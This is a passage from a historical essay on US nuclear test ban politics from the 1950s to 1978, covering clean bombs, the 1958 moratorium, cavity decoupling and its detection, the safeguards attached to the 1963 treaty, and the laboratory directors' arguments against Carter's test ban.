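- They could find the total yield fairly easily, from films of the fireball or the time the shock wave took to arrive.
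- They could estimate the fission yield from samples of the cloud, or from the gamma rays five to ten seconds after the explosion, when nearly all of these came from fission fragments. The gamma-ray method was accurate to within a factor of 1.5 to 2.
- They could instead compare a clean bomb with an ordinary one of similar yield, by firing rockets with instruments through both clouds. This would give away fewer secrets, but the technical work would cost about a million dollars and it would be less convincing.

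The first approach was cheaper, but other countries could combine the two yields with their own debris samples to work out how the bomb was built. The staff considered putting extra materials near the bomb to confuse those countries. Livermore's scientists doubted they could prepare a convincing demonstration in time. Froman reported that Los Alamos was not preparing to help, and remarked that Washington might not want to admit it was testing anything except clean bombs.

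The Commission went ahead with a Livermore device for a shot it named Pinon. The device weighed ten tons before Livermore added lead and borated paraffin to keep neutrons out of the seawater around its barge at Bikini. In May 1958 the head of testing in the Pacific begged Starbird to cancel the shot. He knew of no responsible military proposal to convert the stockpile to clean weapons, and thought doing so would be a "serious crime" against the American people.

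In June several Commission officials calculated that Pinon would produce 350 kilotons' worth of fission products, seventeen times as much as a Hiroshima-type bomb. Its radioactive carbon would cause thousands of genetic defects over the next 5,000 years, and one estimate was as high as 100,000. Starbird himself had worried since February that the explosion might "unduly awe rather than mollify the observers". The administration cancelled the shot that summer.

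By then Senator Clinton Anderson had also challenged the campaign, saying publicly that the military was stockpiling dirtier bombs while the State Department wanted clean ones. A reporter asked Eisenhower whether he could sell a clean-bomb policy in those circumstances. Anderson's charge was hard to answer because Morse had admitted privately that the services preferred ordinary bombs, and York's weight calculation explained why.

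### A second opinion from the science advisers

Eisenhower also took advice from Isidor Rabi, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who chaired a government committee of scientists. By August 1956 Rabi had told him that American weapons were better than Soviet ones, which Eisenhower took to mean that the country could safely accept a test ban. A year later, when Strauss defended very large bombs as a way to make up for poor aim, Eisenhower replied that a 40-megaton bomb would do only about 50 percent more damage than a 10-megaton one. The distance at which a bomb's blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its yield, so a bomb with four times the yield does that damage about 1.6 times as far away. Herken sees Rabi's influence in Eisenhower's reply.

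The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957. Strauss and Teller could treat this as proof that the United States had to keep testing, but Rabi argued that a ban would preserve a Soviet weakness. He told Eisenhower that Soviet hydrogen bombs lacked an important feature, and that Soviet scientists seemed certain to discover it if they kept testing. They would need hydrogen bomb tests to find it, and American monitors would almost certainly detect those. Half a dozen inspection stations inside the Soviet Union would provide further assurance.

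Strauss clashed with Rabi over this in the Oval Office, but in November Eisenhower strengthened the advisers' position by appointing James Killian, the president of MIT, as his science adviser and giving him a new President's Science Advisory Committee. The Bethe panel had split over whether a halt would leave the country better off, but in April 1958 Killian's committee judged that stopping tests would preserve for a few years a technical advantage that the United States would otherwise lose. The committee did not recommend stopping before Hardtack, because its members saw no chance that the Commission and the Pentagon would agree.

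Teller told officials that October that he and his opponents agreed on the facts but interpreted them differently, and he attributed the differences largely to motive. Strauss (1958), in *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss*, recorded that Teller visited him in December and complained that Rabi, Bethe and Robert Bacher, another physicist who advised the government, were the same people who had bitterly opposed the hydrogen bomb. Teller said their advice had been "invariably wrong".

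The advisers' history was a fair reason to check their claims, as Teller's job was a reason to check his. They were useful to Eisenhower mainly because they had access to the same secrets as Teller but did not run a weapons laboratory. They could tell him, for instance, that a lead in weapons might be a reason to stop testing. Nobody had to take their judgment on trust, since Teller, Strauss and the Pentagon were all ready to attack it.

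Eighteen months before this conversation, Strauss had taken Teller into the Oval Office. Now they had less direct access to Eisenhower. Teller planned to write to the President, but expected the White House staff to send the letter to Killian and thought Eisenhower might see only a short, disparaging summary. Strauss agreed that this was likely and suggested going through Goodpaster.

Lawrence changed his position too. Eisenhower sent him to Geneva in the summer of 1958 as one of three American scientists at a conference on how to detect tests. Bethe later said that Lawrence "surprised us" by being willing to accept a ban. Lawrence fell ill during the talks and died that August.

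### The offer of a smaller ban

On 30 July 1958, while the scientists were still meeting in Geneva, Teller and Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, made a new proposal. They sent it to John McCone, who had just succeeded Strauss as the Commission's chairman, and he passed it to the State Department (1958) the same day. They suggested that the United States offer one of two limits:

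1. The United States and the Soviet Union would each release no more than one megaton's worth of fission fallout a year beyond their test sites.
2. Both countries would ban all fallout beyond their test sites, which would still permit underground tests by everyone.

Libby and Teller argued that fallout was the public's strongest objection to testing, and that without an offer of this kind public opinion might force the country "into a complete test cessation". Either limit would let the laboratories keep developing battlefield weapons, clean weapons and light warheads for long-range missiles. The first would also let them fire in the open air some of the shots they needed for an anti-missile system, but Libby and Teller thought the second would be easier to police.

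The first limit was generous. If every bomb got 5% of its energy from fission, a country could set off 20 megatons a year and stay within it. The second would have ended open-air tests, a loss for scientists who studied the effects of large explosions, but the laboratories could have continued nearly all their design work.

The proposal supports the view that Teller cared more about keeping tests than about fallout, since he offered a solution to fallout that made clean bombs much less necessary. He may also have sincerely believed that the country's safety depended on tests, as he told Strauss and many others, and the letter fits both explanations. Eisenhower chose a complete halt instead in 1958, though the 1963 treaty was close to the second option.

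### Why the moratorium began anyway

Eisenhower's government had been moving toward a suspension for months. The State Department's document list *Arms Control and Disarmament* includes a draft presidential statement on suspending tests from spring 1958, which officials then dropped. On 17 June Dulles approved the remaining test plans, including underground shots in Nevada that October. But he told Strauss he wanted the country to remain free to accept a suspension after the Pacific series, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation with Admiral Strauss* (1958).

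In August the scientists in Geneva agreed that 160 to 170 stations could monitor a ban, and Eisenhower offered a one-year halt the day after they finished. In early October, a few weeks before the moratorium, his national security adviser, Gordon Gray, visited the Nevada test site and interviewed both laboratory directors. Gray recorded in *Note From Gray to Goodpaster* that Teller attacked the Geneva plan. American scientists had first asked for 650 stations, and the smaller network could detect underground shots only down to about 5 kilotons. The network would also record about a hundred natural events a year that looked like explosions, 20 or 30 of them in the Soviet bloc and China.

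Inspectors investigating a suspicious event would have to drill for radioactive material within an area ten miles by ten. Teller put the chance of success at 1 in 40,000 for each hole. That is about right for random drilling if the target is some 90 meters across, though inspectors could have improved the odds by looking for roads, spoil heaps and drilling equipment.

Bradbury was much calmer. He told Gray that it was technically correct to say the United States was ahead in weapons, but that the lead "actually means nothing", because the Soviet Union already had bombs big enough to destroy the largest American cities. He also wanted exemptions for peaceful explosions and scientific work, including high-altitude experiments. Both directors asked for exemptions, but only Teller argued that no form of moratorium could benefit the country.

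Goodpaster, who went on the same trip, wrote his own summary of the decision. He thought the suspension was a net military disadvantage and that fallout did very little genetic harm. He weighed this against Dulles's view that American diplomacy could no longer work satisfactorily without a suspension or a visible effort to agree on one. He also mentioned the hope of wider disarmament and the wishes of influential groups at home. Some officials expected the Soviet Union to reject serious inspection, in which case the United States would get credit for the offer without harming its security.

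On this account, the laboratories lost the argument in 1958 because Eisenhower decided it on diplomatic grounds, where their directors had no special knowledge. The science advisers did not make the decision either, but they assured him that a halt was technically tolerable, and the Geneva conference made one look verifiable. He could therefore follow Dulles's advice without overruling all his experts.

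The technical dispute continued after the moratorium began. Underground shots in Nevada that autumn produced weaker seismic signals than the Geneva scientists had expected, and Teller told Strauss in December that tests as large as 20 kilotons could pass undetected. Killian told Eisenhower that the Soviet Union had promptly detected three secret American high-altitude shots, which suggested that the Geneva system could work. The reports could both be true because underground tests were harder to detect than high-altitude ones.

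### How to muffle an underground explosion

Teller had told Gray that the largest loophole was decoupling, or firing a device inside a structure that would keep the shock from passing into the ground. Latter and his colleagues at RAND worked out the theory, which became public in 1959.

1. In an ordinary underground test, crews pack the device tightly into the rock. The explosion vaporizes the nearest rock and crushes the rock beyond it. This sudden outward push sends strong seismic waves through the earth.
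2. In a decoupled test, crews place the device in the middle of a large cavity. The hot gas spreads through the whole space, so it presses on the walls with much less force.
3. If the pressure stays below what the rock can bear, the walls move outward slightly and spring back. Most of the energy remains in the cavity as heat, and the seismic waves are far weaker.

The average pressure on the walls is roughly (γ − 1)E/V, where E is the energy released, V is the volume of the cavity and γ depends on the gas. For the pressure to stay the same in a larger explosion, the cavity's volume must grow in proportion to the yield, so its radius must grow with the cube root of the yield.

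Seismologists measure an explosion by its body-wave magnitude, m, which they calculate from waves that pass through the earth's interior. For a tightly packed explosion in hard, stable rock, a common formula is:

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

Y is the yield in kilotons. For a 5-kiloton shot, log Y is 0.70 and the magnitude is about 5.0. A cavity that muffles the shot by a factor of 70, the usual figure for full decoupling in salt, makes it look like a shot of 5/70, or 0.07 kilotons. Log Y is then −1.15 and the magnitude is about 3.6. Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so analysts would have to pick this shot out from roughly 25 times as many natural events as they would without the cavity.

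One of Teller's suggestions to Gray was that a moratorium should allow any underground shot whose signal stayed below a certain magnitude, perhaps 4.5. He preferred this to a limit on yield. According to the formula, a limit of 4.5 would have allowed tightly packed shots in hard rock of up to a little over one kiloton, and fully decoupled shots of up to about 80 kilotons. In February 1960 Eisenhower offered the Soviet Union a treaty with a limit of this kind, at magnitude 4.75, but the talks stalled after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May.

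### Salmon, Sterling and detection today

When the argument over decoupling began, nobody had tried it with a nuclear device. Chemical explosions in a Louisiana salt mine in 1959 and 1960 supported the theory, but on a small scale. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records that officials at a 1960 White House meeting were keen to begin Project Vela, a research program on detecting underground tests.

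The program ran a direct test a few years later in a salt dome near Hattiesburg, Mississippi. On 22 October 1964, according to the Department of Energy's *Salmon, Mississippi, Site*, the government fired Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton device, at a depth of 2,710 feet. The explosion left a roughly spherical cavity about 17 meters in radius. On 3 December 1966 scientists fired a second device, Sterling, of only 0.38 kilotons, inside the cavity to measure how the muffling varied with the frequency of the seismic waves. This was the first decoupled nuclear explosion underground, according to *Project Sterling. Project manager's report*.

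Sterling showed that decoupling works. The first analysis disagreed with the theory only on the frequency above which the signal fades, which it put at about 10 cycles a second, a quarter of what the simplest theory predicted. *Sterling revisited* traced the error to noise in the records, and its new analysis agreed almost perfectly with the theory. The correction was good news for people trying to detect tests, because it meant that a muffled shot sends out relatively strong waves at high frequencies. Such waves die away with distance, so monitors need stations fairly close to the site to record them.

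The two shots also showed how difficult it would be to cheat. Salmon was fourteen times as powerful as the explosion that its cavity later muffled, so a country that made a cavity this way under a ban would reveal itself with the first shot. *Comparing US and Russian experience with cavity decoupling in salt* examines a similar pair of Soviet explosions, at Azgir in 1971 and 1976. A country could avoid this problem by using a cavity made before the ban or by digging a new one. At Sterling's proportions, a 5-kiloton test would need a cavity about 80 meters across. Its builders would have to remove and hide more than half a million tons of salt, or dissolve it and dispose of the brine, without satellites or informers noticing.

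Detection has improved greatly since 1958. The international network that governments built to monitor the CTBT uses seismic stations, along with sensors for underwater sound, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. It was designed to detect a tightly packed one-kiloton explosion anywhere in the world, and in many regions it does better. In 2006 it detected North Korea's first test, whose yield was below one kiloton. A muffled 5-kiloton shot of magnitude 3.6 would be near the limit of what the network can reliably detect worldwide, though regional stations would have a better chance. Analysts would still have to show that it was neither an earthquake nor a mine blast. Teller's loophole is therefore much narrower but still open, and a 5-kiloton test is large enough to teach designers something about boosted primaries.

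American scientists are still experimenting with decoupling. On 1 October 2026, Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the US government had set off conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a muffled nuclear test. The aim was to get better at detecting a kind of secret test that China has been accused of conducting. Chemical explosives let scientists study the seismic signal under controlled conditions, but they do not produce the radioactive gases that can leak from a nuclear test and prove that it was nuclear.

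## The 1963 treaty and the conditions attached to it

By 1963 American and Soviet negotiators had spent nearly five years arguing about how to tell a small underground test from an earthquake. They ended the argument by leaving underground tests legal in the treaty they signed that August. The treaty stopped the tests that frightened the public but permitted most of what the laboratories wanted to do. To get it through the Senate, President Kennedy promised the laboratories a vigorous program of underground testing.

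### Why underground tests stayed legal

The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders saw inspectors as spies. In December 1962 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier, told Kennedy that he would accept some inspections, according to the Arms Control Association. He offered only two or three a year, and the United States would not go below seven.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had another objection to banning underground tests. In a memorandum to Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, they argued that Soviet scientists could secretly conduct tests too small for monitors to detect and make advances that the United States would miss by obeying the treaty. The Chiefs therefore rejected any ban that did not let the United States legally conduct tests that small.

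A ban on tests in the open avoided this problem, because such tests are hard to hide. Harold Brown, a former director of Livermore and then head of research at the Pentagon, told senators that a country could not count on hiding an atmospheric test above one kiloton. Monitors could detect a 10-kiloton test in space from 100 million kilometers away, about two thirds of the distance to the sun.

Khrushchev had suggested pairing a partial ban with a five-year moratorium on underground tests. Kennedy refused in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. He did not want to ask the Senate for a treaty that would lapse if talks on underground testing failed, and he pointed out that explosions in the air, in space and under water were the ones that added to fallout. His refusal spared the laboratories another halt to all testing. Leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections,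 and the final talks in Moscow took only 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

The treaty's one restriction on underground tests was that no radioactive debris could cross the testing country's borders, according to the summary in *Limited Test Ban Treaty*.

### What the laboratory directors told the Senate

The directors of the two design laboratories gave the Senate opposite advice. *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, lists Norris Bradbury, still the director of Los Alamos, among the witnesses for the treaty. It lists John Foster, the director of Livermore, among the main witnesses against it, along with Edward Teller and Lewis Strauss. The Federation supported the treaty and sent two witnesses.

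Foster's opposition is better evidence of Livermore's official position than Teller's, since Teller had stepped down as director three years earlier. Two other former directors, Brown and Herbert York, testified for the treaty. Both had gone on to senior posts at the Pentagon, where they had to weigh spending on warheads against spending on missiles, radars and other defense needs.

Teller told senators that signing the treaty had been a mistake and that ratifying it would be "an enormously greater mistake", according to Time's *Of Treaties & Togas*. His main worry was defense against missiles. He thought there was a good chance that the Soviet Union had gained a decisive lead through its tests of 1961 and 1962, and that Khrushchev was signing to stop the United States from learning the same things. He also said that Soviet forces could install an anti-missile system, break out of the treaty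 in a day and fire 100 or 500 devices in a week to check the system, while the United States would need about three months to begin useful tests.

FAS lists four things for which opponents said the country still needed open-air tests:

- bombs of very high yield, like the Soviet Union's
- checks on whether missile silos would survive an attack
- an anti-missile system
- warheads that could get past Soviet defenses.

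Bradbury, Brown, York and George Kistiakowsky, a former presidential science adviser, joined McNamara in answering these claims. The United States had repeatedly chosen not to build very large bombs, because several smaller ones destroy more for the same cost. Soviet planners were at least as unsure about silos as American ones, and the United States could allow for the uncertainty by building more silos and spreading them out. Brown said that most of the difficulties of missile defense lay in telling warheads from decoys, tracking many objects at once and getting close enough to the warheads to destroy them, and that more nuclear tests would help little with any of these. Laboratories could develop the interceptor's warhead through underground tests.

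Bradbury and Teller disagreed about the value of the tests the treaty would stop, and their disagreement had changed little since 1958. Bradbury, who had said then that the American lead in weapons meant nothing, could give up a few kinds of test fairly easily. Teller thought a new discovery, especially in missile defense, could still decide a war.

Later events mostly supported Bradbury's side. The Cannikin test of 1971 showed that Livermore could test even a very large anti-missile warhead underground, and the Soviet Union never tried the sudden breakout that Teller described. But Teller was right that underground tests could not answer every question. McNamara conceded that they could not fully show how a warhead would withstand an interceptor's blast.

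### The four safeguards

The Joint Chiefs had doubts even about a partial ban. In a recording from 9 July 1963, released by the JFK Library (2007), Kennedy discusses their opposition with McNamara, the vice president and the Chiefs' chairman, Maxwell Taylor. By mid-August the Chiefs were telling senators that the treaty's military disadvantages were "not so serious as to render it unacceptable". They attached four conditions, which became known as safeguards.

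On 9 September the Senate's majority and minority leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, suggested that the President put his assurances in writing. NZPA-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate* reported that he agreed shortly before the debate opened that day. Kennedy's *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963) gave eight assurances. Some concerned matters such as Cuba and East Germany, but four matched what the Chiefs had asked for.

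| Safeguard | What the government had to provide | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Continue underground tests "vigorously and diligently" | Staff, equipment and money for a larger program in Nevada | Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia |
| Maintain strong weapons laboratories | Staff and buildings | Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia |
| Stay ready to resume tests in the open | People, aircraft and a Pacific base on standby | The armed services and the laboratories |
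| Improve detection of foreign tests | Satellites and ground stations | The Air Force, which ran the detection network, and anyone worried about cheating |

Only the detection safeguard addressed a weakness in the treaty itself. The United States later helped Britain set up monitoring stations, with proposed sites including Mauritius, Fiji and Pakistan (National Security Archive, 2013). The laboratories benefited from this safeguard too, because Los Alamos and Sandia built the detectors for the satellites that began watching for tests in October 1963.

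The United States stayed ready to resume open-air tests in case the Soviet Union broke the treaty. It never resumed them, and several scientists doubted that this readiness was urgent. Some senators asked whether the country could safely wait out the 90 days' notice that the treaty required before withdrawal. Kistiakowsky replied that a typical weapon system took three to eight years to develop, far longer than the notice period. FAS reports that the technical witnesses saw little need to greatly increase any of the four activities, though almost nobody in the hearings questioned the safeguards themselves.

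The promise to maintain the laboratories soon led to requests for buildings. Bradbury, Foster and the head of Sandia testified at a congressional hearing late in 1963. The hearing record includes a Pentagon letter about the safeguards, along with proposals for a $5.9 million radiochemistry building at Livermore, a $2.4 million addition to the administration and computer buildings at Los Alamos, and $655,000 for plutonium research there. The Livermore building would cost more than the extra $4.8 million that the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons chief had sought for both laboratories' warhead work in 1958. Radiochemists use a device's radioactive debris to work out how well it performed, so the building suited a test program that was moving underground.

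It is harder to tell how much of this money was due to the treaty. Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, told the Senate that the laboratories' staffs had grown even during the 1958–1961 moratorium. The laboratories might well have received new buildings without a treaty, but a presidential promise made it harder for a later budget office to cut them.

### Testing after the treaty

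The laboratories conducted more tests per year after the treaty than in most years before it. The table gives the yearly counts from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, which follows the Energy Department's official figures and leaves out joint tests with Britain.

| Year | US tests | Year | US tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 1964 | 45 |
| 1958 | 77 | 1965 | 38 |
| 1959 | 0 | 1966 | 48 |
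| 1960 | 0 | 1967 | 42 |
| 1961 | 10 | 1968 | 56 |
| 1962 | 96 | 1969 | 46 |
| 1963 | 47 | 1970 | 39 |

The United States conducted an average of about 24 nuclear tests a year from 1951 to 1958 and about 45 a year from 1964 to 1970. The totals for 1958 and 1962 were higher, but testing was rushed in 1958 ahead of the moratorium, and the 1962 tests followed the Soviet Union's return to testing.

The public knew of fewer tests than the government conducted. *Announced United States Nuclear Tests*, which omits tests the government was still keeping secret, lists 29 for 1969 and 30 for 1970.

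At least some of this growth came with the safeguards, since the administration told the Senate in 1963 that it would expand the underground program beyond its plans for fiscal year 1964. But the laboratories would have wanted many tests even without the treaty, because the armed services were ordering warheads for new missiles in the 1960s.

Under the treaty, the laboratories could no longer study how a high-altitude explosion affects radar, or fire a complete missile and warhead together. Underground tests also carried a new risk of breaking the treaty by accident. On 18 December 1970, the Baneberry test in Nevada vented a radioactive cloud that rose to 8,000 feet, and instruments detected particles from it across the Canadian border. The government stopped testing for six months while it worked on containment, and the number of tests fell to 24 in 1971.

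These were small losses for the designers, who could still propose a device, predict its yield and test the prediction. In 1958 Teller and Willard Libby had proposed nearly the same terms, a ban on fallout beyond the test sites.

The treaty also made underground testing politically safer. Fallout had been the public's main objection, and after 1963 most Americans no longer had to think about it. The National Security Archive judges that the treaty helped both superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests "a routine event". Kennedy's letter committed the government to continue underground testing until other countries' policies made a wider ban possible, so the laboratories' supporters could describe a cut in testing as a broken promise to the Senate.

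### Whether the safeguards won the vote

The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19. Approval required 66 votes, so the treaty would have failed if fifteen of its supporters had voted against it.

The treaty was probably heading for approval before he wrote his letter. In June William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency (not the Livermore director), had predicted in the Evening Star's *Foster Believes Senators Would Ratify Test-Ban Pact* (1963) that a treaty would be "tough" to pass but would get through. The Foreign Relations Committee backed it by 16 votes to 1 about a week before the letter. By 19 September Frank Lausche, an Ohio senator who had decided to vote against it, was telling colleagues that the treaty "will be adopted", according to the Congressional Record (1963).

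The majority was less firm than these signs suggest. Time reported that several of the 16 committee members had reserved the right to change their minds, while the lone dissenter, Russell Long of Louisiana, said he would probably vote yes if the administration settled certain doubts. Henry Jackson and Stuart Symington, whom colleagues respected on military matters, gave the treaty unenthusiastic support. A newspaper count that a senator mentioned on 19 September listed only five members against the treaty, but nearly four times as many voted against it.

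At least one senator connected his vote with the President's promises. In the debate of 11 September, which appears in CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Vance Hartke of Indiana announced his support and cited the assurances on underground testing and on readiness to test in the open. He also talked about infants and fallout, so he may have already made his decision and been looking for reassurance.

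The letter probably added votes to a majority that already existed. Kennedy wanted those votes, and on 12 September he publicly asked for the "widest possible margin". The safeguards may well have been necessary for Senate approval, though, mainly because the Chiefs had made their support conditional on them. Had the Chiefs opposed the treaty, fifteen reluctant senators could easily have followed them. Three of the Chiefs told senators that the signing in Moscow had not swayed them, and only Curtis LeMay of the Air Force thought he would have opposed the treaty had it not already been signed. Those answers show that most of the Chiefs did not feel trapped by the signing, but not whether they would have accepted the treaty without safeguards. Their earlier opposition suggests that some would not have.

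The conditions did not secure the laboratories' agreement. Bradbury already thought a halt to testing tolerable in 1958, and Foster opposed the treaty although they promised his laboratory, Livermore, money and tests. The laboratories were compensated whether or not their directors supported the treaty, and Livermore received what the Joint Chiefs had asked for. In 1995 President Clinton used an expanded version of the conditions, with six safeguards.

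### The 1974 yield limit

The 150-kiloton ceiling on underground tests also did little to restrict the laboratories. According to the National Security Archive, Nixon accepted it because the Soviet Union kept pressing for a comprehensive ban, which senior Pentagon officials strongly opposed. The two governments set the limit to begin on 31 March 1976, which gave the laboratories almost two years after the signing to fire larger shots. American tests fell only from 22 in 1974 to 20 in each of 1976 and 1977. President Carter considered the limit irrelevant because he wanted to end testing altogether.

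## Warhead reliability and the failure of Carter's test ban

After taking office in January 1977, President Jimmy Carter set out to negotiate a comprehensive test ban with no time limit (Leonard 2017). The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore objected that without tests the country would slowly lose confidence in its existing warheads. This argument had a large effect inside the government, and by the summer of 1978 Carter had shortened the proposed ban to five years and then to three, and had agreed to announce that he intended to resume testing afterwards. The argument does not fully explain why no treaty followed, because the talks with the Soviet Union and Britain continued into 1980 and ran into other trouble.

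### Why an old warhead might fail

Senator Claiborne Pell, who led Senate hearings on testing in 1977, could not see why the nuclear parts of a warhead would wear out, since they decay so slowly. Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, agreed that plutonium has a half-life of 24,000 years but said the problem was chemical. A warhead holds highly reactive materials in a confined space for decades, where they corrode and change. After 20 years, he said, a major fraction of the warheads might not work. The exchange appears in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977).

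The laboratories' argument had several steps:

1. Parts of a warhead deteriorate, and inspectors who take sample warheads apart find the damage.
2. The factories make new parts. By then a supplier may have stopped making the old material, or safety rules may forbid it, so the new parts differ slightly from the ones in the tested design.
3. Designers calculate whether the difference matters, but they cannot fully trust their models of boosting.
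4. They therefore fall back on judgment learned from tests, which the laboratories lose once testing stops.
5. In the end only a test explosion can settle the doubt.

Batzel accepted that in theory a factory could rebuild a weapon exactly as before. "In practice, changes are always made," he wrote, often for ordinary reasons such as saving money. He was especially worried about the fourth step because, in his experience, technical staff who never face experimental results "eventually become unable to recognize that they are becoming incompetent."

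Supporters of testing could point to past defects. Around the time of the 1958–1961 moratorium, Los Alamos put a safer chemical explosive into the warhead for the Army's Sergeant missile, after a fatal accident with the original type. When the laboratory tested the altered warhead in 1963, it yielded far less than the designers expected. Livermore fixed a fault in a Polaris warhead by replacing the nuclear system with a different, tested one.

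Such cases were uncommon. Donald Kerr, the acting head of defense programs at the Department of Energy, told reporters in 1978 that the country had conducted "upwards of a dozen" tests in 30 years to check the quality of the stockpile. Even fifteen would have been under 2% of the more than 800 tests it had conducted by then. According to FAS's *Public Interest Report* for October 1978, Kerr admitted to the Federation by telephone that no weapon in the stockpile had deteriorated so much that it would not work. Inspectors had found corrosion that would have reduced reliability later if left alone.

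### The directors' testimony in 1977

In March 1977, two months after Carter took office, Representative Jack Kemp, a New York Republican, sent both directors a list of questions about a comprehensive ban. Their replies entered the public record that September, when the directors testified to the Senate on the 150-kiloton treaty.

Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos since 1970, told Kemp that with ample money, no restrictions on materials and enough non-nuclear testing, the stockpile could last as it was for at least ten years. By his estimate, a five-year ban therefore carried little risk for existing warheads. He was much more pessimistic about keeping skilled people, and doubted that the country could keep the ability to design weapons for more than a few years without tests. He expected the Soviet Union to manage better, because it could hold a team of specialists together by government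 order.

Officials at the energy agency that funded the laboratories gave the Senate Foreign Relations Committee a similar forecast. They expected confidence in the stockpile to stay high for up to five years and fall significantly after 10 or 20. They listed ways to slow the decline, including laser fusion research, non-nuclear tests of components, theoretical calculations and small but continuous production runs. The government later used much the same methods in its Stockpile Stewardship program.

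The laboratories wanted tests for more than reliability. In his testimony, Agnew listed several purposes, including understanding the science, preparing for future military requirements and supplying warheads for new missiles. He listed fixing problems in deployed weapons last and said this happened "on occasion". A ban would have ended testing for all these purposes, but the directors' strongest argument against it concerned repairs to deployed weapons, the least frequent use.

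Senators could not easily check how strong the reliability argument was. Clifford Case of New Jersey asked how many tests a year went toward keeping the stockpile reliable. Alfred Starbird, who had run the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons division in the 1950s and now held a similar job at its successor, replied that the detailed breakdown was secret because it would help the Soviet Union understand the American stockpile. Officials gave the committee some classified answers, but the public could not see them. Case complained that without such numbers the senators were "just talking about words".

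Pell asked what a ban would do to the laboratories' workload. Agnew said less than half of Los Alamos's work was on weapons, and perhaps a fifth to a third of that was directly connected with tests. This would put about 10% to 17% of the laboratory's work at risk. He added that closer surveillance of old warheads might make up for the loss. Batzel thought Livermore would need 60% to 80% of its existing effort just to keep the stockpile reliable. These answers suggest the directors were not mainly defending their budgets, although they had an interest in telling Congress that the money should continue.

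Both directors also went beyond their technical role and made political judgments that did not depend on whether warheads aged. Agnew opposed any further limit on testing until the Soviet Union agreed to real cuts in missiles and conventional forces. Batzel first wanted to see what other arms control the negotiators could obtain.

### From an unlimited ban to a three-year ban

In late 1977, planners for the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked how the country could keep its warheads reliable under a test ban, for instance by settling on a few standard designs, and what it would cost to freeze the materials and manufacturing processes. The government had no agreed answers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing, Proliferation, Weapons* (1980) reports that in April 1978 the Chiefs nevertheless told the Secretary of Defense that they could not support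 a ban that ruled out the tests needed to maintain confidence in the warheads.

Senior officials debated a British proposal for a fixed-term test ban at the White House on 2 May 1978. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* records that General David Jones, speaking for the Chiefs, opposed a ban on the grounds that the United States could not verify it well enough and that the laboratory directors believed they could not keep adequate confidence in the stockpile without testing. Jones then acknowledged that the directors had been commenting on an indefinite ban rather than a fixed-term one, and the officials agreed to ask them again.

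So the most senior military officers had based half of their case on a technical opinion about a different treaty. The laboratories' view strongly influenced the meeting, although neither director attended.

Harold Brown, now Secretary of Defense, had sat on the Bethe panel, which warned in 1958 that a permanent halt to testing would harm the weapons groups. He now wanted the government to announce a plan to resume testing when the treaty expired, not just keep the option. He said a plan would make it easier to retain laboratory staff and win over Congress. It would also shift the burden of proof to supporters of the ban, who would have to argue for extending it. The State Department feared that announcing such a plan would undermine the treaty's main purpose of discouraging other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

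The Chiefs and the Department of Energy also wanted the treaty to permit tests of three to five kilotons. Carter ruled out tests at the kiloton level, and his directive of 20 May, now in the Digital Library of Georgia, called for a five-year ban. Ten days later the Chiefs replied that this involved "significant military risks".

At another meeting on 12 June, James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Energy, argued that if the laboratories could not conduct kiloton tests, the choice between a three-year and a five-year ban would decide whether they kept their capabilities. A White House official offered to put the question to Carter, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. Three days later Agnew and Batzel met the President and objected to a five-year ban on tests of any yield.

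Carter then changed the terms. He wrote "ok" on *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*, in which his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, set out a treaty that would end automatically after three years. Carter would tell the Senate that he intended to resume testing then unless studies and a vigorous program of safeguards showed this was unnecessary. The treaty would allow experiments with a nuclear yield below 100 pounds of TNT. The United States would also accept ten simple seismic stations in the Soviet Union instead of fifteen, some of them larger.

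### Agnew's claim and the reply from Bradbury, Garwin and Mark

Agnew was sure that he and Batzel had made the difference. In Mulkin's *The View from San Diego*, an interview he gave to *Los Alamos Science* after leaving the laboratory, he said that Schlesinger had arranged the meeting and that it lasted almost two hours. He said they had "turned Carter around" with facts, so Carter did not introduce the treaty. As evidence, he cited the many enemies he and Batzel had made on the other side.

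The order of events supports a smaller claim, that the directors may have tipped a decision others had prepared. The three-year limit came after the meeting, and the directors had asked for something in that direction. But the Defense and Energy departments had preferred the shorter term since at least 2 May, and Schlesinger had pressed for it three days before the directors arrived. Carter still refused to allow kiloton tests, and he did not abandon the treaty. His negotiators worked on it for another two years but never finished a text that he could send to the Senate.

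Agnew also told Mulkin he thought people believed laboratory directors because everyone knew they had "nothing personal to gain". A ban would not have changed his salary, but it would have changed the laboratory he led, and he had told the Senate so.

In August 1978 some equally experienced people gave Carter the opposite advice. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had advised Los Alamos since 1950, drafted a letter to the President. Norris Bradbury, Agnew's predecessor as director, and Carson Mark, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division until 1973, signed it with him, and Hans Bethe endorsed it. They told Carter that the Department of Energy could keep the existing weapons working without tests for as long as anyone wanted.

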